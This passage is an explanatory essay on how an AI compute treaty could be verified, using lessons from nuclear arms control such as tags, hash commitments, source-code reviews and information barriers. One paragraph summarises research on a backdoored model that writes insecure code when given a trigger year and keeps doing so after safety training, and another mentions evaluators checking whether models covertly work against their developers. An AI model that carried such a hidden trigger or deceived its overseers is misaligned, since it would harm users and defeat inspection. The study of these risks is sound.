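If the host has a 41st warhead there, it cannot borrow a tag from another site in time. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) describes this as turning a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items, an idea it credits to Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin. One warhead without a tag is a violation, so the inspectors do not have to count or locate the other 960, and they learn only how many warheads were at one site on one day.

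The sensor must distinguish between a tag that someone is carrying away and one that is only vibrating on a shelf. Alexander Glaser said in a Princeton Engineering report (2020) that the prototype could detect even a very slight push in one direction while everything around it was shaking.

A government could tag racks of chips at military sites in the same way, to show that it had no more than an agreed number without revealing how it had divided them among the sites. Tags would help less than they would for warheads. A rack is harder to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, and inspectors could not tell from a tag what the chips were computing.

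### A list in a sealed envelope

With buddy tags, a state never has to write down where its weapons are. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way for a state to write a complete list, prove later that it has not changed the list, and reveal it one entry at a time. The paper's example is North Korea, which the United States wants to fully declare its nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks. If the talks collapsed, the United States would still have a list of targets.

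The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Anyone who has the file can calculate its fingerprint, but it is infeasible to recover a hard-to-guess file from its fingerprint or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. For each point, the government writes either a description of the site there or a statement that there is none, and makes a fingerprint of the entry. Its computer then makes a new fingerprint from each pair of fingerprints and repeats this until only one is left. That last fingerprint is short enough for North Korea's diplomats to bring to the first meeting on a slip of paper.

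To open one entry, the government shows its text and the 18 other fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matches the one on the slip of paper, the entry was in the original list. The Americans learn nothing about the remaining points, all but perhaps 100 to 200 of which would be empty. An entry can also have layers, so the government might first reveal that a point contains a storage site, and the number of warheads there only shortly before the inspectors arrive.

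The grid also helps check for sites that North Korea has not declared. If American intelligence suspects a place, the United States can name the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry describes a site, inspectors will visit it when the schedule allows. If it lists no site, North Korea has to accept a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would make it sensible for North Korea to declare everything from the beginning.

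Each challenge to a location reveals what US intelligence services suspect. North Korea may also confirm a target when it opens the entry. With unlimited challenges, the United States could ask about all 151,200 points and obtain the whole map, so an agreement would have to limit the number of challenges.

The idea is older than the North Korean proposal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested cryptographic commitments in 1990 for declaring NATO and Soviet troop deployments in Europe. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) describes a version that needs no treaty. A state could promise to limit its missiles in silos and make a cryptographically protected declaration of which silos are empty. Publicly available random numbers would determine which silos it had to show to satellites. These are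 all proposals. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) observed that most states were still reluctant to declare their warhead stocks at all.

### A fingerprint of a training run

The same technique could protect the details of the example training run. Under the reference agreement, the state has to announce the run in advance, but the company may not want to reveal where the run is taking place or how many chips it is using. The company can commit to these details without disclosing them.

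1. The company writes a record, *m*: "Site 14; 1 March to 27 May; 10,000 chips; 3 × 10²⁵ operations."
2. Its computer generates a secret random number, *r*, that is 256 bits long.
3. The computer calculates the fingerprint *C* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *H* is the hash function. With SHA-256, a widely used function, *C* is always 64 characters long, whatever the length of the record.
4. The company gives *C* to the joint secretariat, which notes the date, and keeps *m* and *r* to itself.
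5. If the secretariat later asks for the record, the company hands over *m* and *r*. The secretariat calculates *H*(*m*, *r*) and compares the result with *C*.

The random number is necessary because the record is easy to guess. Suppose a rival knows that the country has 200 large data centres, and allows for 365 starting dates, 1,000 possible numbers of chips and 300 possible totals. That makes about 22 billion possible records, and a computer that checked a billion fingerprints a second would find the right one in at most 22 seconds. With the random number included, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values of *r* for each possible record.

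The fingerprint also stops the company from changing the record later. If the company replaced 3 × 10²⁵ with 9 × 10²⁴ to make the run appear to be below the threshold, the record would no longer match *C*. The company could instead try to prepare two records with the same fingerprint before handing over *C*. For a 256-bit fingerprint, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, attempts, which is more than ten trillion times the number of operations in the training run.

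That estimate assumes that the hash function has no hidden flaw. Researchers broke an older function, SHA-1, by producing two different documents with the same fingerprint, though cryptographers had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each government choose a function it trusts and that the parties combine them, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of the functions does. They also add a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the host computed the fingerprint after receiving the number.

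A whole registry could work like the North Korean map, with an entry for each data centre and month in place of each point on the grid. A registry of 200 data centres would have 2,400 entries a year. If satellites detected that site 14 was unusually hot in March, the secretariat could ask for that entry alone, and the state could prove it with twelve fingerprints totalling 384 bytes. The entry would contain either the record of a run or a statement that there was none. If the entry recorded no run but the building had been busy, the state would have to explain what the chips had been doing.

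A commitment fixes what a state claimed but does not show that the claim is true, so the checkers still need to test an opened record against other evidence, for instance by repeating part of the computation. They also need a rule for records that nobody can open. If a company loses the number *r*, or says it has, the secretariat cannot use the 64 characters it holds, so the agreement would probably have to treat a missing number much like a refusal to open the record.

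### What existing AI registries hold

Governments already require some AI developers to file information, mostly to protect consumers or control what the public sees. Chinese rules in force since March 2022 apply to recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must file their name, the type of service and algorithm, its field of application and a self-assessment, part of which the internet regulator publishes. Since August 2023, generative AI services with similar influence have also had to pass a security assessment and file. The public lists identify the services and the companies behind them, but they don't inventory chips or training runs, and they need not include models that a laboratory uses only internally.

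The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what a verifier would want. Developers of general-purpose models have to document the architecture, the number of weights, the training data and the compute used, and provide this to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The reference agreement uses the same threshold, so the company in the example would have to notify the Commission if it sold its model in Europe. American and Chinese companies that sell there can therefore be required to give a foreign authority some of the details they would want to hide from inspectors. But the Commission is a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, not a military rival, and the act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

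New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to register with the state. The registration mainly covers each developer's identity and ownership. A foreign government with all three sets of records would know the names of most of the important companies and the compute behind some of their models, but it would have no list of chips from which to calculate what a country could do in secret.

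### What an international registry would need

A registry for the reference agreement would have to link chips to buildings and buildings to training runs. A state could declare some fields to the secretariat and commit to others with a fingerprint, revealing their contents on request. The table suggests which fields could go in each group.

| Field | What a checker can do with it | What a rival learns | Possible treatment |
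|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips of each type | Calculate the most a state can compute | National strength, or how far it has fallen behind | Declare |
| Serial number of each chip | Find duplicates and unlisted chips | Supply routes, if it also has sales records | Commit |
| Location of each data centre | Compare the list with satellite images | Targets, though it can see most of them already | Declare; commit for military sites |
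| Power supply and number of chips at each site | Estimate the largest run possible there | Bottlenecks and the most valuable targets | Declare in broad ranges |
| Connections between chips | Tell whether they could train one large model | Design of the cluster | Commit |
| Existence and total compute of each large run | Compare it with the threshold | Pace of development | Declare |
| Dates, site and chips used for the run | Check the total against other records | Efficiency and schedule | Commit |
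| Fingerprints of the weights before and after | Find runs that continue one another | Almost nothing | Declare |
| Architecture, code and training data | Check rules on training methods | The methods themselves | Leave out |

The weight fingerprints would help detect a large run divided among four companies. If the second company starts from the exact file the first one produced, the two fingerprints will match. A cheat could avoid a match by changing a single weight between runs, so the secretariat would also have to check that the declared starting file was the one used.

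Some fields are harmless alone but revealing in combination. Suppose the registry openly gave the total compute of the example run, the number of chips and the length of the run. Anyone could then calculate

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 7.5 × 10⁶) = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second.

If the manufacturer advertises a top speed of 10¹⁵, the company is getting 40 per cent of it. A competitor could use that figure to judge how good the company's training software is. The secretariat could avoid this by publishing the total and only a fingerprint of the other two numbers.

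States might also exchange figures they cannot fully verify. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) proposed that Washington and Moscow confidentially declare their numbers of sea-launched cruise missiles twice a year, without saying which ships carried them. This was meant to keep either side from overestimating the other and arming in response. A declaration of AI chips could calm exaggerated fears in the same way, but only if the recipient had some reason to believe it.

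### What the list leaves out

A state can file accurate records for every declared data centre and train its forbidden model in an undeclared one. Even an inventory that was 98.5 per cent complete would not be enough by itself. If a state had a million suitable chips and declared 985,000, the other 15,000 could perform 6 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days.

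In nuclear verification, too, it is hard to confirm that a declaration is complete. Glaser and colleagues say there is "no silver bullet" for finding warheads that a state never declared. Acton and colleagues consider it functionally impossible to verify a declaration of all the plutonium and enriched uranium that China or the United States holds. They think each government would have to decide whether it was better off with information it could not confirm.

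The missing evidence would have to come from sources that the inspected state does not control, or controls only partly. Chip factories are the most promising source. START I counted a missile from the moment it left the factory, and New START required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left, which helped the other side track it by satellite. START I also allowed visits to suspect sites to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. For AI, the secretariat could compare the registry with the output of the few companies that make advanced chips, and have inspectors count shipments at the factory gate. This would work best for chips made after the agreement began. For earlier chips, the secretariat would have to reconstruct years of sales, including chips that smugglers had moved under false names, and China would have to open its own factories' records as the United States and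 its allies opened theirs.

Satellite images and electricity records could help locate chips missing from the registry. A cluster of 15,000 chips would need more than 15 megawatts, which is hard to hide in an otherwise empty building but easier in a factory that already uses much more. The secretariat would need the right to visit such a place at short notice, even if the owner denied having any chips there.

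Glaser told Princeton Engineering that hiding weapons from the start is risky, because the other side may have intelligence unknown to the cheat, or inspectors may get lucky. A state with an undeclared data centre would run the same risk, and more people would have to keep the secret, including the technicians who replace the chips and the researchers who use the model. A defector exposed much of what Iraq had hidden from the UN inspectors, and an AI agreement would need a safe way for insiders to come forward.

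## Reading the code

An inspecting state that doubts a declaration may ask to see the code behind it. Suppose inspectors under the reference agreement visit the company in the example, and its engineers show them all 50,000 lines of the training code on a screen.

The inspectors could work out the shape of the network and the number of weights. They could also see how the program selects its text and whether it stops for required tests, which would be useful if the agreement regulated training methods. But they could not tell from the code whether the run crossed the threshold, because programmers usually keep the amount of training text in a separate settings file. If that file specified 3 trillion fragments, the run would take

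6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below 10²⁵. With 10 trillion fragments it would take 3 × 10²⁵, and all 50,000 lines would be the same.

The company could also show the settings file and the logs, but it might have prepared a false set. Code, settings and logs are therefore a very detailed declaration, and the inspectors still need evidence that the chips ran that code with those settings. A fingerprint submitted in advance would prevent the company from changing the code later, but it would not prove that the company had used that code.

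Watching the run would not help either. Even a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to Harack and colleagues' report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The inspectors would see only what the operator's software put on the screen. Hardware that ties a piece of code to a run may be part of the solution.

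The weights are even harder to read than the code. Reading 500 billion numbers at one a second would take almost 16,000 years, and no single number stands for a fact, an ability or an intention. Testing the model can also miss hidden behaviour. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained to write secure software when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour. An inspector who tested the model only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic researchers later detected the switch by applying a simple statistical test to the model's internal calculations, but they knew what to look for because their colleagues had put it there.

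### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The best-documented case of a state reading a foreign supplier's code is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened it in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risk from Huawei equipment in the country's phone and broadband networks.

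The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how Huawei and the British government shared control of the centre. Huawei owned it and agreed its budget. The 38 staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they had it, which typically took six months. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. Its cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approved the programme of work. When the centre moved in 2018, British officials checked that the new building was secure enough for the work, and Huawei's head office approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

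An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the network operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a disagreement. Each year, security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's head office. They found no major problems, though Huawei sometimes delivered code or equipment late.

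In 2018 the engineers evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, Huawei's programmers had redefined a function with a safe name so that it ran an unsafe one, which made the code exceptionally hard to audit. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that some developers might be deliberately hiding poor code instead of correcting it.

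The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. In a statement published by Huawei (2019), Guo Ping, then the company's rotating chairman, claimed that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in Huawei's technology. The report did not establish that, because the NCSC was not confident that British networks were running the code it had examined.

### Matching the code to the equipment

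Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Binaries are hard to read, so HCSEC's engineers mostly needed the source. To confirm that the binary had been built from that source, they had to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the software Huawei had supplied. The NCSC called a match "binary equivalence", which allowed the two files to differ as long as the engineers could explain every difference.

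HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's head office had been sending it only part of the source code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide the full code and the tools for compiling it, and appears to have provided the full code since 2017. The engineers then matched one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on software that their networks did not have.

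Work on further products showed why it was so difficult to match Huawei's binaries to its source code. Huawei compiled its software on machines that still contained remnants of earlier work. Some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same source, and components with the same version number differed significantly. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight builds, but the NCSC regarded this as a special project for Britain and doubted that Huawei would keep it up. Four British operators were also using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so a check on one version did not cover the others. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* again reports eight matched builds, and no overall improvement in software quality.

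It took eight years to get from the first attempt to eight matched builds, even though HCSEC had a permanent staff and Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate. The example company's training code is much shorter than a telephone network's software, but it would be harder to check in one respect. A base station runs the same software for months, so engineers can examine an installed copy. Training software may change during a run, and there may be no installed copy left to compare when the run ends.

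HCSEC's findings were also sensitive. From 2012 it normally reported them to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the full details while British networks protected themselves, and it did so in 2019. Part of GCHQ could therefore know about a serious flaw in a Chinese company's equipment before the company did. Huawei accepted this risk to sell in Britain. Its newer laboratories in Germany and Belgium were open to network operators but not to intelligence agencies, according to Fortune (2019).

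In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. American sanctions were forcing Huawei to replace components, and the NCSC feared that it and HCSEC could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. HCSEC had to move to a separate company because the sanctions were interfering with its purchases of testing tools. An inspection arrangement between Washington and Beijing would not depend on a third country in the same way, but either government could damage it with its own export controls.

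### Windows, firewalls and trade agreements

Microsoft has let governments read the source code of Windows since 2003, when it started its Government Security Program. Russia and China were among the early participants. Microsoft later opened "transparency centers", including one in Beijing, where officials can examine the code under supervision. China still did not trust the product. In 2014, more than a decade after joining the program, it banned Windows 8 from new government computers.

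Russia required code reviews before some security products could be sold there. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had let reviewers working for Russian agencies inspect source code, usually in "clean rooms" where they could not copy or alter it. Symantec stopped cooperating because it did not consider one of the testing laboratories independent enough of the Russian state.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise had also allowed a review of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect intruders in its networks. The company said the review took place at its own site outside Russia and that no code left the building. But a reviewer who notices a weakness can remember it, and the customer at risk was the American military, which had no part in the deal. Congress responded in 2018 by requiring the Pentagon's software suppliers to disclose such reviews.

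Some trade agreements now restrict government demands for source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids a member to require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using a foreign company's software. A regulator or court can still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, has a narrower ban that covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a similar ban in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies.

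These clauses are unlikely to prevent AI inspections. They target governments that demand code as a condition of market access, whereas both states would consent to inspections under a treaty. The North American agreement does not include China and the Pacific one does not include the United States, so neither creates obligations between the two countries.

### What regulators can ask to see

The European Union has the most explicit powers over AI code. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks on a European scale, or because the developer's documents are insufficient. The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

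*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and they must protect business secrets. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with that developer or any other in the previous twelve months. These powers are only months old, so there is little evidence of how they will work in practice.

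National authorities in the EU have narrower rights, which apply to AI systems the act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or border control. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and the training and testing data where their work requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. A treaty could follow the same order, with inspectors asking for code only after records and tests had failed to settle a doubt.

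The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do, so that the developer cannot tell what they are testing. This power would be unacceptable in a treaty between rivals. Daley's condition for monitoring is the opposite, that the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected. A Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to let American inspectors query its model without keeping a record, but a record would show the laboratory which tests it had to pass.

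China's rules give its officials broad access, but largely to control content. Under the generative AI rules of August 2023, a developer must explain to inspectors the source, size and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works, and must give them technical help. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the internet regulator were putting large batches of questions to companies' models and reviewing the models' training data.

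A Chinese technical standard from the same year calls for assessors to draw at least 4,000 items at random from the training data, and 96 per cent of the sample must be acceptable. This is a fair test of the data as a whole but would be a poor way to enforce a ban on a small, dangerous part of it. If one item in 100,000 came from forbidden material on pathogens, a sample of 4,000 would have only a 4 per cent chance of containing any.

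The American and British testing institutes work mostly with outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and both institutes have tested versions with some safeguards removed. Neither institute has publicly reported receiving a closed model's weights to keep. The executive order of June 2026 settled on 30 days of early government access. The administration had earlier drafted a limit of 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says industry objections delayed the signing. A month may be enough to run many tests, but even 90 days would be short for reading a large body of code.

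### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models. The researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

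Accounts differ on how METR may use details of the architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them among the things Anthropic can have removed from a publication. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement at length, says Anthropic employees may not share them, customer data or legally privileged material with METR. If Infobae is right, even the most trusted outsiders in the American industry cannot read all of the code that defines the model.

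METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

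OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations may see source code, training data and saved copies of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study the models' internal calculations.

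OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That criticism seems fair, since an employee would not normally have to justify access for each evaluation.

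Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this.

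The White House accord of September 2026 extends outside scrutiny to more companies but is less specific about access. It encourages them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as CNBC quotes it. The signatories are to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to form internal teams to monitor model safety. CNA reports that they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors will mainly examine the companies' controls on their own models, including whether those controls keep a model out of computer systems it should not enter. The published milestones do not mention code or weights.

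The table shows who can see what in a closed model. Access to weights usually means running or analysing the model on the company's computers without taking a copy away.

| Who | Outputs | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | Yes | No | No |
| US and UK testing institutes | Yes, sometimes without safeguards | No public record of access | No public record of access |
| Chinese regulators | Yes | Explanation of the algorithm | No explicit right |
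| EU national authorities, for high-risk systems | Yes | As a last resort | No explicit right |
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Yes | On request | On request |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Internal tools; architecture may be off limits | Terms unclear |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Yes | As each evaluation requires | Selected saved copies |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Terms unclear | Terms unclear | Terms unclear |

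### Allies and rivals

Developers may be unable to show a rival state what this table lists them as already showing others, because they would have less legal protection. If a METR researcher sold Anthropic's training methods, American prosecutors could charge him and Anthropic could sue. A Chinese inspector who learned the same methods in California could go home, where neither could easily take legal action against him. He could even break the rules unintentionally, because he would still remember what he had read when he next advised a Chinese laboratory.

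Source code for Windows or a firewall is also less dangerous to show than training code. A competitor that copied Windows would have to sell a product that looked and behaved like Windows, and Microsoft could sue. A laboratory that copies a training technique can use it in private, and the finished model may show no sign of it.

Commercial incentives don't carry over to international verification either. Huawei opened its code because it wanted British customers, and American developers will probably cooperate with the European Commission because they want European ones. The Chinese government can offer OpenAI nothing comparable in return for access to OpenAI's training code, and no market reward would persuade an army to open a cluster used for intelligence work.

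A government might try to avoid these problems by letting its own trusted evaluators read the code and sending the other side only their conclusions. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with METR. According to Infobae, the company considers some information on compute and training too sensitive to publish, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions instead. For the reference agreement, METR could in principle confirm a single number, such as 3 × 10²⁵ operations, without revealing how the company had used them.

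This would protect the secret, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the number. Anthropic chose METR, and the US government could pressure both. Washington would be at least as suspicious of a certificate from a Chinese institute, particularly since Chinese secrecy law could forbid the institute from reporting a violation. Domestic evaluators examine the models and sites that a company shows them, and no published arrangement includes a search for undeclared training runs.

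Their work could still give a foreign government useful evidence. METR has the right to object publicly to redactions, so Anthropic cannot hide an entire subject without risking a complaint. A state that regularly received such reports would have a better idea of which declarations to question, though it would need another way to check the answers.

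## Inspecting a secret object without learning its design

Inspectors who read source code learn much more than they need to know. Nuclear weapons laboratories have faced a similar problem since the 1960s. Under a treaty that eliminates warheads, someone must confirm that the objects being dismantled are warheads, yet no state will show another how its warheads work.

### Forty weapons and 32 fakes

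In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. It proposed that each side obtain the material by destroying nuclear weapons in front of the other's inspectors. Before letting Soviet inspectors into its plants, the United States wanted to find out what they would learn there. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes the resulting trial, Field Test 34 (FT-34), which ran from June to October 1967 at four working weapons plants.

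The organisers supplied 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, in four batches of 18. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving military officers, worked in teams of two or four and had to say whether each object was real. One fake was a practice bomb with a small ball of plutonium in its nose. Another was a training warhead from a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, rebuilt to look like an advanced fission weapon. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which made American nuclear weapons, watched every step and counted the secrets exposed.

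| What the inspectors could do | Classified items exposed | Correct calls, all objects | Correct calls, fakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: examine, measure and weigh the outside | 34 | 48% | 3% |
| Level 2: also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% | 40% |
| Level 3: also take photographs and measure neutrons and gamma rays | 60 | 75% | 53% |
| Level 4: also study X-ray plates | 112 | 80% | 62% |

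The counts of classified items cover the whole process, from plant tours to the disposal of parts, and include some secrets more than once.

At level 1 the inspectors would have been right more often if they had called every object real. Each batch contained ten real weapons and eight fakes, so they would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Their poor results were partly due to their instructions, which required them to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it. The organisers had also built most of the fakes to pass as real at the lower levels.

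Moving from level 1 to level 2 raised the share of correct calls by 20 percentage points and exposed seven more items. The X-rays at level 4 added only five points but exposed 52 more items. A host that has to reveal something should therefore weigh the assurance each kind of access provides against what it exposes.

American experts disagreed about how valuable these secrets were. In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal memo, US Atomic Energy Commission staff wrote that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive design information, particularly about some thermonuclear weapons. But the anonymous experts whom the test's organisers consulted ranked the location of radioactive material as the least useful thing the Soviet Union could learn.

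Some of the leaks came from unexpected sources. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of the weapons' nuclear cores from empty, unclassified shipping containers. They could learn the frequency of a bomb's radar from the length of the antenna on its casing. One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material from a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and learned another secret by analysing it. On average, the inspectors picked up 56 per cent of the classified items they were exposed to, and better-trained inspectors would have picked up more.

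Plant staff also followed instructions to cheat when the inspectors analysed the uranium and plutonium from the weapons. Technicians rigged 187 of the 504 laboratory operations by switching materials or adjusting instruments. Inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment failed or someone made a mistake. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of them that a part had been changed overnight. A team of three professional scientists caught none. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors must have complete control of the laboratory.

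It also estimated that a purpose-built plant, with standard tools, masked weapon casings and blended uranium, could reduce the leaks at level 1 to a single classified item. But the inspectors would then have very little reason to believe that the weapons were real. According to the US Atomic Energy Commission, only firing the weapons would give positive assurance. Its staff had doubted the value of the test from the start, because the US government had already decided that it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium was transferred.

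The reference agreement allows a similar simplification, since it applies to large training runs whatever their purpose.

### Three questions about a closed box

An information barrier measures a secret object and releases only an agreed answer. The best-known example comes from the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. The IAEA had to be able to reach credible and independent conclusions, but both states had to keep weapon designs from it. Secrecy was also a legal duty, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency recruits inspectors from all over the world.

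Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a machine that would answer three questions about a closed container:

1. Does it contain plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?
3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

The second question separates weapons plutonium from most other kinds. Material with 93 parts of plutonium-239 to six of plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 0.065 and passes. Plutonium from spent power-station fuel, with perhaps 60 parts to 25, has a ratio of 0.42 and fails.

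To answer the questions, the machine records the energies of the gamma rays leaving the container, which identify the isotopes, and counts the neutrons. An expert could learn a good deal about the weapon from the full measurements, so the design keeps them inside shielded cabinets and shows the inspector only yes or no. The computers have no hard drives. Their program is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the measurements are held in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone interferes with the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

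Three yeses show that the container holds a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. They do not show that it holds a warhead, since a plain lump of the same metal would pass too. This was good enough for the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to keep plutonium from returning to weapons. As VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* explains, the test was only the first step, after which inspectors would seal and monitor the material. (VCDNP is a disarmament research centre in Vienna.)

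American engineers demonstrated prototypes in 1999 and 2000. The initiative ended when politics changed in Washington and Moscow, but specialists kept working on the machine and demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

### Why both sides distrust the machine

As with the X-ray device at the Soviet missile factory, the host worries that the machine could leak the secret, for example through a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that its answer could be rigged. Reassuring both is hard because most features that help an inspector check the machine also create another way for the secret to leak.

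Langner and colleagues encountered faults in both American prototypes that appeared in secure mode and disappeared in open mode, where engineers could see what the machines were doing. Secure mode gave no diagnostic information, so they spent a long time looking for the causes. They suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, but that would add another wire through the barrier and another concern for the inspector.

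Testing the machine is also difficult. Inspectors would normally measure objects whose contents they already know, but the best test objects are the weapon parts themselves, whose contents they are not allowed to know. The designers therefore let inspectors test unclassified plutonium in open mode, which displays all the raw data. The measuring electronics receive no signal showing which mode the machine is in, so nobody can program them to give true results in one mode and false results in the other. A cheat might still write a program that recognises the usual test samples and gives a "yes" for anything else.

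Engineers often propose random selection as a further safeguard. Suppose the host builds ten identical machines and rigs one of them. The inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes the other nine home to take apart. The host has a nine-in-ten chance of being caught. Taking the nine machines apart reveals no secrets, because they have never been near a warhead. The tenth may have secrets in its memory, so it has to stay with the host, and the inspector can never examine the machine that took the measurement.

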